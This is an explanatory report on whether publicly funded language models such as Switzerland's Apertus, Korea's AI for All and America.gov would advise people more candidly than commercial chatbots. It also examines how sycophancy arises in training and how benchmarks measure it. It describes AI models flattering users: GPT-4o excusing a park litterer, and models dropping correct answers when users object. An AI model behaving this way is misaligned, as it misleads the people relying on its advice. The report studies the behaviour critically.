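# Public-option AI models as advisers: does removing the commercial motive remove flattery?

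## What a public option in AI is, and what counts as flattery

A public option is a service that a government provides or funds, and that competes with private services without replacing them. In artificial intelligence, the term usually means a language model for public use, built by public institutions or with public money. A language model is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it; ChatGPT runs on one. Supporters' reasons for wanting such models include price, access, independence from a few large firms, and the hope of franker advice. Chatbots tend to tell people what they would like to hear, and a company earns more when its users come back. A public body doesn't need that revenue, so its model could perhaps be blunter. Whether that follows depends on what causes models to flatter, and the pursuit of revenue is only one possible cause.

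### Public models, and what people confuse with them

A public option is a government programme that offers an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private providers of the same service. This definition comes from Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, the law professors who wrote the 2019 book *The Public Option* (quoted in Roosevelt Institute, 2026). The usual example is the United States Postal Service, which carries parcels alongside FedEx and UPS. Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance* groups it with public schools and public golf courses, which also have private counterparts. State universities are another example. In the *Introduction* to a later volume, Alstott and Sitaraman point out that public options are much older than the debate over health insurance, which is the only context in which many Americans know the phrase.

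Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, apply the idea to language models. Under their proposal, the government can hire private contractors, but it decides which data the model trains on, what feedback shapes its answers, and whose interests come first. Other proposals don't include a public model. For example, Tejas Narechania and Sitaraman argued in 2023 for public cloud computing and public data. These would help competition but would do little about flattery alone, because anyone who rents public computing can still train a model to please its users.

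At least four arrangements are called public AI. The difference that matters most for flattery is who trains the model and decides what a good answer is.

A public model in the strict sense is one like Switzerland's Apertus. Public AI, a non-profit that hosts Apertus, describes it as the work of a public institution. The people who choose its training data and training signals work for public bodies.

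Non-profit models come from private organisations that have no shareholders and don't answer to voters. One of the best known is Olmo, made by the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle.

Free access to a private model is different from a public option. In May 2026, OpenAI and the government of Malta announced that every resident could have ChatGPT Plus, normally $20 a month, free for a year after completing a course from the University of Malta, as TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* reports. The model is the same one OpenAI sells everywhere else. Residents who have relied on it for a year are likely subscribers, so the company may still have a commercial interest in pleasing them. The terms are hard to check because the government has refused to publish the contract, saying it contains commercially sensitive information, according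 to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*.

Some government websites run on private models. In September 2026, the US government opened America.gov, a chatbot that directs people to federal services. Its chief designer described it as trained on official sources but also said it runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that Google has confirmed its part. Officials control the web page and the documents the chatbot draws on, but any habit of agreeing with users that the two models learned in training came from the companies.

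Real programmes mix these. In South Korea, the state subsidises chatbots that private consortia run, largely on Korean models. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* presents the programme as an example of treating AI access as national infrastructure. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani treat who pays, who controls and who sets the purpose as separate political choices. That seems right here too, since public payment alone does not determine how a model answers.

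### When agreement is a fault

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people ask strangers to judge something they did. One poster found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch. A human reader replied that the poster was in the wrong, because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins, and that bins can attract vermin. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the same post to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. The model's reply supported the poster, calling the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

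In this report, "flattery" means what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the facts, or the user's own interests, call for something else. Early tests used questions with a known answer, such as whether Nice is the capital of France. Requests for advice seldom have one, so Cheng and colleagues borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by approving of what the user did. It can also do so by omission, such as by hedging when a firm recommendation was due or accepting a premise that a friend would have questioned.

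But agreement is often correct. A user may be right, may have stated a preference that is theirs to have, or may be grieving and want that acknowledged. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its automatic grader first classifies the user's claim (as valid, refuted, contested, a matter of faith or values, and so on) and then assesses the model's response. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error. This matters for a public adviser because a developer could lower a crude agreement score by making the model contrary, without improving its advice.

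Models that change their answers raise the same difficulty. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) separates "regressive" changes, in which a model gives up a right answer after the user objects, from "progressive" ones, in which it gives up a wrong answer. But its overall sycophancy rate adds the two together, and *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that this treats correcting a real mistake the same as caving in. The regressive rate is the safer figure to use because it leaves out those corrections.

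### The stages of training, and where people's judgements enter

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the result of the one before.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, which may be a word or part of one, across web pages, books and other writing. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Nobody grades the model's output at this stage, but people's judgements still enter through what they wrote, including arguments in which someone backed down, and through the developer's choice of which texts to keep. Some developers add a mid-training stage on a smaller and better selection of text; *Olmo 3* (2025) lists one, followed by a further stage for long documents.

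In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gives the model requests with example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides what a good answer looks like. Very often another model writes them, and such text is called synthetic data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that a sizeable part of the SFT data behind the open models they studied came from the leading commercial models. Those open models therefore learned partly from the commercial models' idea of a good answer.

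Preference training is the stage at which a model is trained to win people's approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic procedure. Paid workers compare several answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust the first model until its answers score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. With either method, if the workers even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the model can learn to favor agreement too, whether or not anyone intended it.

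The people who compare answers vary between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of such choices. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors who compare models on an open website. Community Alignment used annotators in five countries to capture differences in values. When people judge answers because someone pays or asks them to, the signal is rater approval. A company with a product can also collect user approval, such as thumbs-up clicks or choices between two answers in the middle of a conversation, and measure retention, which is whether people return or keep paying. Instead of human raters, a developer can use an AI judge, a language model that scores answers by a written rubric. Human judgement then enters mainly through the rubric, which the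 developer may base on a charter, a published statement of the principles by which the model is meant to answer. A rubric that rewards "supportiveness" can favour agreement, as human raters can.

The last stage in many recent training recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A checker tests whether an answer is right, in mathematics for instance, and the model gets a reward only if it is. People choose the tasks and set the rules for checking, but the score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer.

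Commercial practice is messier than this sequence. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and their makers have not released the full details. To see at which stage flattery enters, researchers therefore have to study models from the few developers that publish intermediate versions, and those models are small.

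### Three measures

SycEval tests whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The tester asks a question in mathematics or medicine, then disputes the answer with increasing force, first by simply contradicting it, then by claiming expertise, then by giving an argument, and finally by inventing a citation.

The opinion test of Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) checks whether a model echoes a view the user has just stated. In Yang and colleagues' version, the user gives a short autobiography that includes some firm beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that side with the user.

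ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, measures whether a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. A judge model marks whether each answer soothes the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. ELEPHANT also counts how often the model finds forum posters not at fault when other readers had blamed them.

The three tests measure different things, and their results need not agree. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini-1.5-Flash the least sycophantic of their eight models, while Fanous and colleagues had found a Gemini model the most sycophantic of their three. SycEval grades only correctness, so a correct answer with undeserved praise passes, as *FIGS* points out. On the Perez test, no single answer is a mistake, since a model may side with a conservative for good reasons. Only a rate of agreement well above one half, over many users, suggests that the model is following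 the person and not the argument. ELEPHANT needs its human comparison because accepting the asker's framing cannot always be a failure. The human advisers in Cheng and colleagues' data accepted it in 60% of cases.

### Two explanations and a third source

The case for a public adviser depends on flattery having a commercial cause. A company needs customers to return, and people return to what makes them feel good, so the company trains, tests and releases models that have this effect. Yang and colleagues write that developers tend to gain from the extra engagement that flattering models bring, while users bear most of the risk. If the commercial motive is the main cause of flattery, a model with no revenue to protect should flatter noticeably less.

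The rival explanation is that flattery comes from training on approval, whoever pays for the training. Sharma and colleagues were the first to set this out in full, with evidence. In the human choices they analysed, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Those choices were made by hired workers rather than customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so a ministry that hired the same workers and gave them the same instructions would presumably get much the same data, and a model that had also learned to match users' views.

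Both can be partly true, and they overlap in practice. A firm that cares about retention has to turn that goal into a training signal, and its users' clicks are the obvious source. Evidence that approval teaches flattery therefore doesn't rule out the commercial motive as a cause, since that motive may affect whose approval the firm collects and how hard it trains on it. The informative case is a model whose developer sells nothing but still trains on people's preferences.

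Sycophancy may not have a single cause, either. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 published versions of models from five families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the user's request, before any training on human ratings. Giving way when the user objects to an answer was largely absent from the base models but present in every version that had gone through later training. Yang and colleagues, using a different set-up, saw base models abandon correct answers, so the second finding is less secure than the first.

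Deference in base models points to a third source of flattery, the text that models learn from. Some of it is human writing, in which people often defer to one another, and the rest is synthetic data. A public laboratory that refused advertising, charged nothing and hired no raters could still fine-tune its model on answers from a commercial chatbot that had learned from approval, and perhaps from customers. Yang and colleagues could not measure how much flattery is passed on this way, because the companies behind the original chatbots do not publish how they train their models.

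## The proposals and their argument from incentives

Much of the case for public models goes back to Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. One of their early essays on the subject appeared in the magazine Foreign Policy in June 2023 and is also available on Schneier on Security as *On the Need for an AI Public Option*. They compare the AI assistants of the near future to a butler who hears everything in the house and secretly works for a company. If the problem is the butler's employer, a different employer should help. Later proposals share this reasoning, though the proposed systems differ a good deal.

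### What each proposal would build

In the 2023 essay, Schneier and Sanders ask Congress to fund and direct a programme, guided by experts in federal agencies, that develops models for anyone to reuse. Only the models need to be public. Chips, data centres and most applications can stay private, which makes the plan affordable for a government. They estimate the computing cost of one training run at upward of $100 million. They also reject two cheaper substitutes. Licensing a finished model from a large company would give the public no detailed view of the training and no control over it. They think non-profits still depend on private interests, which can change, as they did at OpenAI.

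In 2024, Sanders and colleagues proposed an agency to run the programme. Their "Centers for AI Services" would resemble the federal body that runs Medicare and Medicaid, but on the scale of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. Congress would fund the agency, which would offer its models to all US consumers at a reasonable cost, perhaps with a basic chatbot built on them, and leave specialised assistants to private firms. Schneier and Sanders extend the plan to state and local governments in their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy*. In an extract published as *How to build AI for democracy*, they see public models as a competitor that sets a minimum standard of openness and availability for private ones.

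The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that credits Schneier and Sanders with coining the term "public AI", takes a broader view. Its white paper calls for universal access, ultimate public control, and funding that keeps the results permanently public. Some of its projects would supply ingredients, such as computing power and data, to anyone who builds models. Others would be complete services for the public, similar to a utility, but the paper lists none as existing in 2024. Governments, philanthropists or partnerships with companies could provide the money, and users might pay fees that cover running costs.

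Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) wrote *The National Security Case for Public AI* for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. They want the federal government to own data centres and cloud computing, organise public data, develop models and hire its own AI specialists. They would also regulate private AI companies much like public utilities. Their main worry is that the United States will come to rely on a few dominant firms for its defence.

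Pascal and Sanders (2025) then argued in *Why US States Are the Best Labs for Public AI* that the American states should go first. They point to Massachusetts, which has authorised $100 million for a public AI hub, and to New York's computing consortium, Empire AI. They propose a modest plan in which small teams adapt existing open models to particular tasks, such as renewing a driving licence or getting medical services. This saves the cost of training a model from scratch, but the state also inherits whatever tendency to agree with users the model has already learned.

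In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) start instead from the observation that public models already exist and people don't use them. They blame bureaucracy, a shortage of risk capital and a lack of skill in making products. They propose that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland combine their national laboratories and favoured companies into one "Public AI Company", as European governments once did to compete with Boeing. Governments would buy shares and commit in advance to using its models, and the company would sell access to other customers.

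The most recent proposal is Ezra Klein's, from a New York Times essay that New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026) dates to 31 May 2026. In a reprint of the essay, Klein's *There’s something else we should be worrying about*, he suggests in a single sentence that there should perhaps be "at least one frontier-level model under direct public control", meaning one about as capable as the best private models. He gives more space to buying computing power for universities and public agencies, and to guaranteeing a market to companies that solve public problems. He also imagines a model that does people's taxes with them and guides them through government services.

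Few of these plans are for a general adviser that someone might ask about a divorce or a business idea. An assistant that only handles tasks like licence renewal has little occasion to flatter anyone. The basic chatbot of Sanders and colleagues comes closest to a general adviser, along with the public tutor and medical adviser that the Public AI Network suggests.

### The faults the proposals set out to cure

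| Proposal | Main faults of private AI | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | A few companies control a vital technology and serve themselves | Users will rely on an assistant that secretly serves a company |
| Sanders and colleagues | Concentrated control, use of private data, no public say | Dominant firms exploit their users |
| Public AI Network | Concentrated control, unequal access, lack of accountability | Platforms lock customers in |
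| Sitaraman and Pascal | Reliance on a few lightly regulated firms | The government's own dependence on suppliers |
| Pascal and Sanders | Companies put shareholders before citizens | Companies breed dependence in order to profit |
| Tan and colleagues | US and Chinese dominance, loss of national control | Countries' dependence on foreign AI |
| Schneier and Sanders | Concentrated control, secrecy, the profit motive | Not a stated reason |
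| Klein | Too little computing power and effort for public problems | A passing mention of "cognitive and social atrophy" |

None of the eight proposals gives flattery as a main reason for a public option. Six give concentration of power as a main reason. Klein and the Public AI Network focus most on access, the Vanderbilt and Airbus proposals focus most on national control, and Schneier and Sanders repeatedly bring up openness about training. Only Pascal and Sanders include the dependence of ordinary users in their account of how AI companies earn money, and they discuss it in one sentence.

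So the hope of franker advice mostly goes beyond these proposals. A public model that flattered as much as ChatGPT could still break up a concentrated market or widen access, which is the aim of most of them. Dependence is also a separate fault from flattery. People depend on maps and search engines that never praise them, and a company can keep its customers by making it hard to move their data elsewhere.

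### The argument, step by step

If we put together what the proposals say about motives and add what they leave out, the argument for a franker public adviser runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that sell AI have to earn a return for their investors.
2. They profit when users come to depend on their models.
3. Flattery brings users back, and so adds to their dependence.
4. A public body doesn't have to make a profit, and it has a duty to serve the public.
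5. **A model's behaviour follows its owner's motive. (No proposal proves this step.)**
6. So a public model would advise more candidly than a private one.

Pascal and Sanders supply the first two steps, writing that AI companies cannot serve the public interest because their business model is to grow very fast while "breeding user dependence on their systems". The third step has to come from research on flattery, such as Yang and colleagues' remark that developers tend to gain from the engagement that flattering models bring. Schneier and Sanders supply the fourth when they write in the book that public developers have "no shareholders to placate financially".

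The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. The Public AI Network quotes the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who says that corporations are AIs with a built-in "objective function" (the quantity to be maximised), which in their case is money. This comparison makes the step look easier than it is, because a company's objective is profit, while its model's objective is whatever score the developers use in training, such as the approval that a reward model predicts. The company's motive affects the model only where somebody turns it into a training signal, for instance by rewarding answers that keep people talking.

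Without a profit motive, a ministry would still have to decide what to reward in training. If it hired raters as companies do, their preference for answers that agree with them could lead its model to flatter users too.

Sanders and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, since the training decisions they reserve for the government include choosing "pro-social feedback". But they don't say who would give the feedback, or how it would differ from what companies collect. The Public AI Network wants developers to change direction in response to the public, and hopes public services can better give people what they want. Whether that would reduce flattery depends on how developers ask people what they want. A citizens' assembly could discuss how a model should answer someone about to put their savings into a bad investment, while a thumbs-up button under the answer would record only whether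 that person liked it.

The argument works better against commercial bias than against flattery. Pascal and Sanders also warn that AI companies have an incentive to favour advertisers and corporate partners. If a chatbot recommends a mattress because the manufacturer paid for the recommendation, a public service that refuses such payments removes the cause. Flattery can survive even in a service that takes no money from anyone, because users may like it and reward it with a click.

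The fourth step fails for some of the proposals. Tan and colleagues want their Public AI Company's long-term success to depend on competing with ChatGPT and Claude. Its managers would make "commercial decisions based on customer needs, not political favor", and early on they would build "data flywheels", loops in which use of a product produces data that improve it, which attracts more use. This may well be the right way to get people to use a public model, but it also brings back the reason to please them. The company would have public shareholders but a motive much like OpenAI's. A service that has to cover its costs from fees also needs its users to return, even if it never earns a profit.

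A more cautious version of the argument is easier to defend. Schneier and Sanders say that public AI "can more easily" follow democratic principles, a claim about what its developers are free to do. Applied to flattery, this means that a public developer could train a model to disagree with people without losing revenue if some of them left. The developer would still have to decide to do so and find a method that works. This version does not depend on a general law that models resemble their owners. It supports the conclusion that a public model could be more candid if its developers made candour a goal, which is weaker than step 6.

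### Could a government build it?

Critics of the public option have mostly questioned whether the state is competent to build it. In June 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied to Klein's essay with *The government has no business in AI*. The reply argues that governments are good at running programmes with clear rules, such as Social Security payments, and bad at producing commercial services quickly. Its examples are the tax authority's expensive struggle to replace old software and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the website for buying health insurance. It also argues that a government would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers with the richest companies in history, that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres, and that the model "would be obsolete before it was finished".

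Supporters have several replies. Sanders and colleagues point out that federal agencies already operate space observatories, particle colliders and nuclear weapons. They admit that the Webb telescope ran decades late and billions over budget, but note that private projects also fail and that companies often give up sooner. Schneier on Security concedes that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but holds that broader access would be worth it. Pascal and Sanders would leave the most advanced research to companies. They compare a state's task to running a health-insurance exchange rather than curing cancer.

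Both sides cite the bad launch of Healthcare.gov. The Competitive Enterprise Institute takes it as proof that government can't build software. Sitaraman and Pascal treat it as a failure of contracting out and a reason to hire more engineers into government. One bad launch can't settle which of them is right, and a website for comparing insurance plans is a poor guide to training a language model.

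The objection about pace is strongest against Klein's version, because he asks for a frontier model. Even people who favour public investment doubt that a single mid-sized country could build one. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) calls a British equivalent a mistake because of the scale and capital required, and recommends a national laboratory for open-source AI instead. Tan and colleagues agree that spending $30 million on a public model doesn't seriously challenge the leading companies. They mention $2 billion as the price of a leading model in 2025, about twenty times Schneier and Sanders's figure for a training run two years earlier, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

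Being behind the frontier matters for an adviser in two ways. First, a model can't warn an owner about a flaw in a business plan unless it can find the flaw, so a weak model may approve a bad plan even if it has no tendency to flatter. Second, people have to choose to use the model, and a candid public model that few people use would do little to change the advice most people get. In July 2025, according to Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% even in France.

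Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, replied to the Vanderbilt paper point by point in *A critique of the call for public AI* in October 2024. He objects that the state doesn't need to do the work itself, since the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have relied on contractors for decades to provide national computing facilities. The contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example. He finds the idea of "affordable" public AI staff absurd and says that higher pay alone wouldn't keep good engineers in a slow bureaucracy. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget.

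Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated part of this. They say years of contracting out have left the government dependent on expensive consultants and less able to judge what it buys, so some in-house expertise would be worthwhile even where companies do the building. I think both sides can be right, because "contracting" covers quite different arrangements.

Sanders and colleagues accept laboratory contractors that train a model to the government's specification. Under that arrangement, the agency can decide what the raters see and what the training rewards. If the agency licenses a finished chatbot instead, the seller has already made both decisions. For flattery, the terms of the contract therefore probably matter more than who employs the engineers. Governments use a range of arrangements in practice. A later Vanderbilt paper, with case studies from nine countries, treats outsourced provision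 and public options as separate approaches, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*.

### Could a government be trusted with it?

Lockwood also attacks the assumption that public owners have better motives. He quotes Sitaraman and Pascal's claim that public AI would be "free from conflicts of interest or the whims of powerful private citizens", and answers that American campaign finance alone makes this absurd. He reads the paper as comparing real companies with an ideal government. His criticism is fair to that sentence but less fair to the whole paper, because in another passage he quotes, Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI.

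Schneier and Sanders concede that public bodies "can be corrupted too", and that a public model could be nationalistic or help a government oppress its own citizens. They answer that voters can remove a government, whereas users have little say in how a company is run, especially if it has few competitors. Lockwood replies that companies are accountable too, since a firm's share price generally falls when it harms society. That seems too optimistic about flattery, which may raise revenue as long as customers enjoy it.

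The supporters don't entirely agree on how much elections should affect a public model. Sanders and colleagues worry that a new administration could uproot it every four to eight years. Pascal and Sanders prefer the states partly because most have had steady single-party control, which gives long projects time to mature. They also cite a 2023 Gallup survey in which 59% of Americans trusted their state government and 67% their local government, well above the federal level. But a party that seldom loses has less to fear from voters, so this stability also weakens the check that Schneier and Sanders rely on.

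Elections are a poor way to correct how a chatbot talks to people. Voters might punish a government whose model spread propaganda or leaked their medical questions, because journalists could expose either one. Flattery is harder to notice during a conversation, and a voter who enjoys it has no reason to complain.

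## Publicly funded assistants in operation

By late 2026, Switzerland had released a public language model, the United States had opened a government chatbot, and South Korea was about to offer its whole population a free assistant. Public money supports all of them, but the arrangements behind them have little else in common:

| | Apertus (Switzerland) | AI for All (South Korea) | America.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
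| Who trained the model | Public universities | Mostly Korean companies | Google and Elon Musk's AI company |
| Who pays | Public institutions | The state and the companies | The US government |
| Who runs the chat service | Public AI, a non-profit | SK Telecom, KT and Kakao | The US government |
| What counts as success | Reuse by other organisations | Number of users | One entry point for federal services |
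| Use so far | Four million downloads | Launch planned for 15 December 2026 | Open since September 2026 |

### Apertus and the service that hosts it

Researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL (the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne) and partner institutions built Apertus and trained it on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. The first version came out in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. Apertus comes in two main sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The licence lets anyone, including companies, use and change the model.

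Apertus's developers didn't set out to replace ChatGPT. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says the model "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and describes it as something organisations can build on. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim's (2026) review for the news service Swissinfo, Oleg Lavrovsky, who looks after Apertus's user community, similarly calls it a foundation for others to adapt rather than a finished product.

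By that standard the first year went fairly well. Ibrahim reports four million downloads, at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derived models. The deployments are better evidence of use than the downloads, since an organisation can download a model many times or never run it. The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with Apertus, which helps its migration office most because that office handles personal papers in several languages. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to prepare local political news and to search years of parliamentary transcripts. AI Singapore adapted the model for South-East Asian languages.

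None of these uses involves giving personal advice to a member of the public. Translating a residence permit gives a model no opportunity for flattery, so the best-documented successes of Apertus are weak evidence of how it would behave as an adviser.

Someone who wants to ask Apertus about a divorce can use the Public AI Inference Utility, a chat site that opened on the day the model was first released ("inference" means running a finished model to produce answers). Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the organisation as the model's official international deployer. Public AI offers the small version without a login and the large one through its main chat site. It lists public computing centres in Germany and Australia among its partners, but also Amazon Web Services and Intel, and it credits staff from both companies with helping it deploy models at national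 scale. It doesn't give a number of users, so it is unknown how many people take advice from Apertus.

Under this arrangement, one organisation deals with the public and another trains the model. A company like OpenAI both collects the thumbs-up clicks and decides what to do with them, whereas the Swiss developers would have to get such signals from Public AI or another host. EPFL's announcement mentions that version 1.5 incorporates feedback on the first release, but it doesn't specify what kind. A canton's complaint about mistranslated documents would be quite different from a count of which answers people enjoyed.

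### How good Apertus is, and what it costs to run

Some early users called Apertus "unusable", according to Ibrahim. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with the model, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. In the team's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well below others of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning, the last of which matters most for an adviser.

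Part of the gap comes from the decision to make the models open. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that a fully open model can't use some data, which affects its performance. Still, Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation, especially for Switzerland's four national languages and for sensitive documents.

The most useful comparison with a commercial model comes from Liip, a digital agency in Zurich. Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions from the city's official website, in two versions. The main version has used GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, since the end of July 2026. The other uses Apertus 1.5. Liip (2026) put the same 20 questions to both and also scored their answers to real users, using its own automatic scorer:

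| | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 20 questions (1 to 6) | 4.70 | 5.15 |
| Good answers to the 20 questions | 75% | 95% |
| Good answers to real users | 59% | 87% |
| Faithfulness to the source documents, real users (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The two versions tied on 12 of the 20 questions, Luna won six, and Apertus won two. The difference was larger in real use, but the two versions had different users, who may have asked different things. When Liip put 25 questions from real users to both versions, the average scores were only 0.16 points apart.

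These numbers compare two whole systems, and the Apertus system had some disadvantages unrelated to the model. Its search component was different and sometimes found the wrong documents. When asked for Zurich's population, for example, it ranked statistics from 2010 to 2013 above the current page. Apertus also costs Liip roughly four times as much per token as Luna, so Liip gave it half as much source text to keep the cost per question similar. A higher running cost can therefore make a public model's answers worse even when the model itself is good enough.

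Liip didn't test for flattery. Its questions covered topics such as paper collection and tax declarations, and none included a belief or plan that the chatbot could endorse. But one question does bear on candour. Asked who the mayor was, Apertus 1.5 replied that the documents it had been given didn't contain the name. Liip calls this an "honest refusal", but it scored 2 out of 6, while version 1.0 had earlier scored 3 with a name that Liip describes as outdated. A city that chose its chatbot by this score alone would be rewarding guesses. To avoid this, public bodies have to decide in advance that admitting ignorance is sometimes the right answer.

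Ibrahim gives no figure for what Apertus costs the Swiss public, but reports that the project takes up a significant share of the available public computing resources. Lavrovsky acknowledges some debate about this. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027, and catching up would take more training, and so more of those resources.

### Olmo, a non-profit model

Ibrahim lists Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus among the few models whose weights, training code and training data are all open to inspection. The institute is private but receives public money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed about $75 million to it for building fully open models, alongside a contribution from Nvidia. The institute also relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power.

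This supports part of Schneier and Sanders's worry that non-profits still depend on private interests. If Google or Nvidia withdrew, the institute might have to train smaller models or train them less often. But this dependence seems unlikely to make Olmo flatter anyone. Neither company gains anything obvious when someone enjoys a conversation with Olmo, and supplying chips doesn't give a company control over which answers the training rewards. In terms of motives, Olmo is therefore close to a model whose developer has nothing to sell.

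### South Korea's AI for All

In July 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced a programme to give the whole population a general AI assistant. 서울신문's *정부, 전국민 사용할 ‘모두의 AI’ 만든다…연내 출시 목표* (2026) reports that the ministry is acting because a third of the population doesn't use AI, and most users rely on foreign services that could raise their prices or tighten their limits. The ministry wants everyone to have a free chatbot without usage limits, and an agent that finds public benefits and applies for them on the user's behalf.

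Six bidders applied, and in August the ministry chose three consortiums, led by the telecom companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. At least half of each service has to run on Korean models that meet the ministry's standard, and at least 30% on Korean models from other companies. The consortiums may use foreign models to fill gaps, such as very difficult reasoning, but the state won't pay for the foreign models.

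Most of the models belong to private companies, so these companies decide what a good answer is. The state influences the choice of models through a separate contest for the best Korean one. 세계일보's *‘국대 AI’ 3파전 압축… 산업·서비스 활용 부문서 당락 갈렸다* gives the marks available in the second round: 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' judgements. Users' approval therefore carries some weight before a model reaches the free service. A start-up called Motif had the best published score on the main international benchmark but was eliminated, apparently because it did worse on usability and practical use.

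#### Who pays

The state is giving the three consortiums 512 Nvidia B200 chips to share for the last four months of 2026. The ministry values each chip at 6.6 million won a month, so the support is worth about 13.5 billion won, while the three teams left in the model contest are getting chips worth about 120 billion won over six months. The consortiums must also contribute their own money. State support should last until the end of 2030, but Digital Trends (2026) reports that the amount from 2027 depends on annual evaluations and budget talks.

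Whether the chips are enough depends on how people use the service. Before the ministry chose the operators, The Korea Times (2026) estimated that 256 chips could in theory serve 18.4 million people a day. The estimate assumes a medium-sized model and four questions per person, each with an answer of about 500 tokens. People who want advice on a serious personal problem will often need much more than that, and larger models serve fewer people per chip. Under the ministry's plan for three winners, two of them would get only 128 chips each.

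The operators can also seek revenue. According to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, a question-and-answer report from the ministry's July briefing, the basic functions must be free, but companies may charge for advanced features or put advertising in them. The companies also hold the users' data, which they can use to improve their services with the user's consent or after removing personal details. TechRadar reports that the ministry cited the use of prompt data as an example of a revenue model.

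So the commercial motive remains in this programme. The state covers part of the costs for a few years, during which the companies have to build a business that can continue without the subsidy. *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) lists building such a business among the problems the companies still have to solve.

#### What the ministry counts

According to 이 (2026), in *[현장] 흥행 여부가 성적표…한국형 챗GPT, 이용자 수로 평가한다*, ministry officials told companies in July that the size of the user base would be the core measure of success, ahead of benchmark scores. An operator with very few users could lose its place after an annual evaluation. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, justified this at the briefing by saying that the performance people notice matters more than technical scores, and that people won't use a service that performs badly.

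Neither account of the briefing lists a satisfaction survey or a test of whether the advice is right among the criteria. Lee treats the number of users as evidence of quality, which works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can see that a train booking failed, but someone who gets warm approval for a poor investment may not learn that it was poor until years later, and will probably keep using the service until then.

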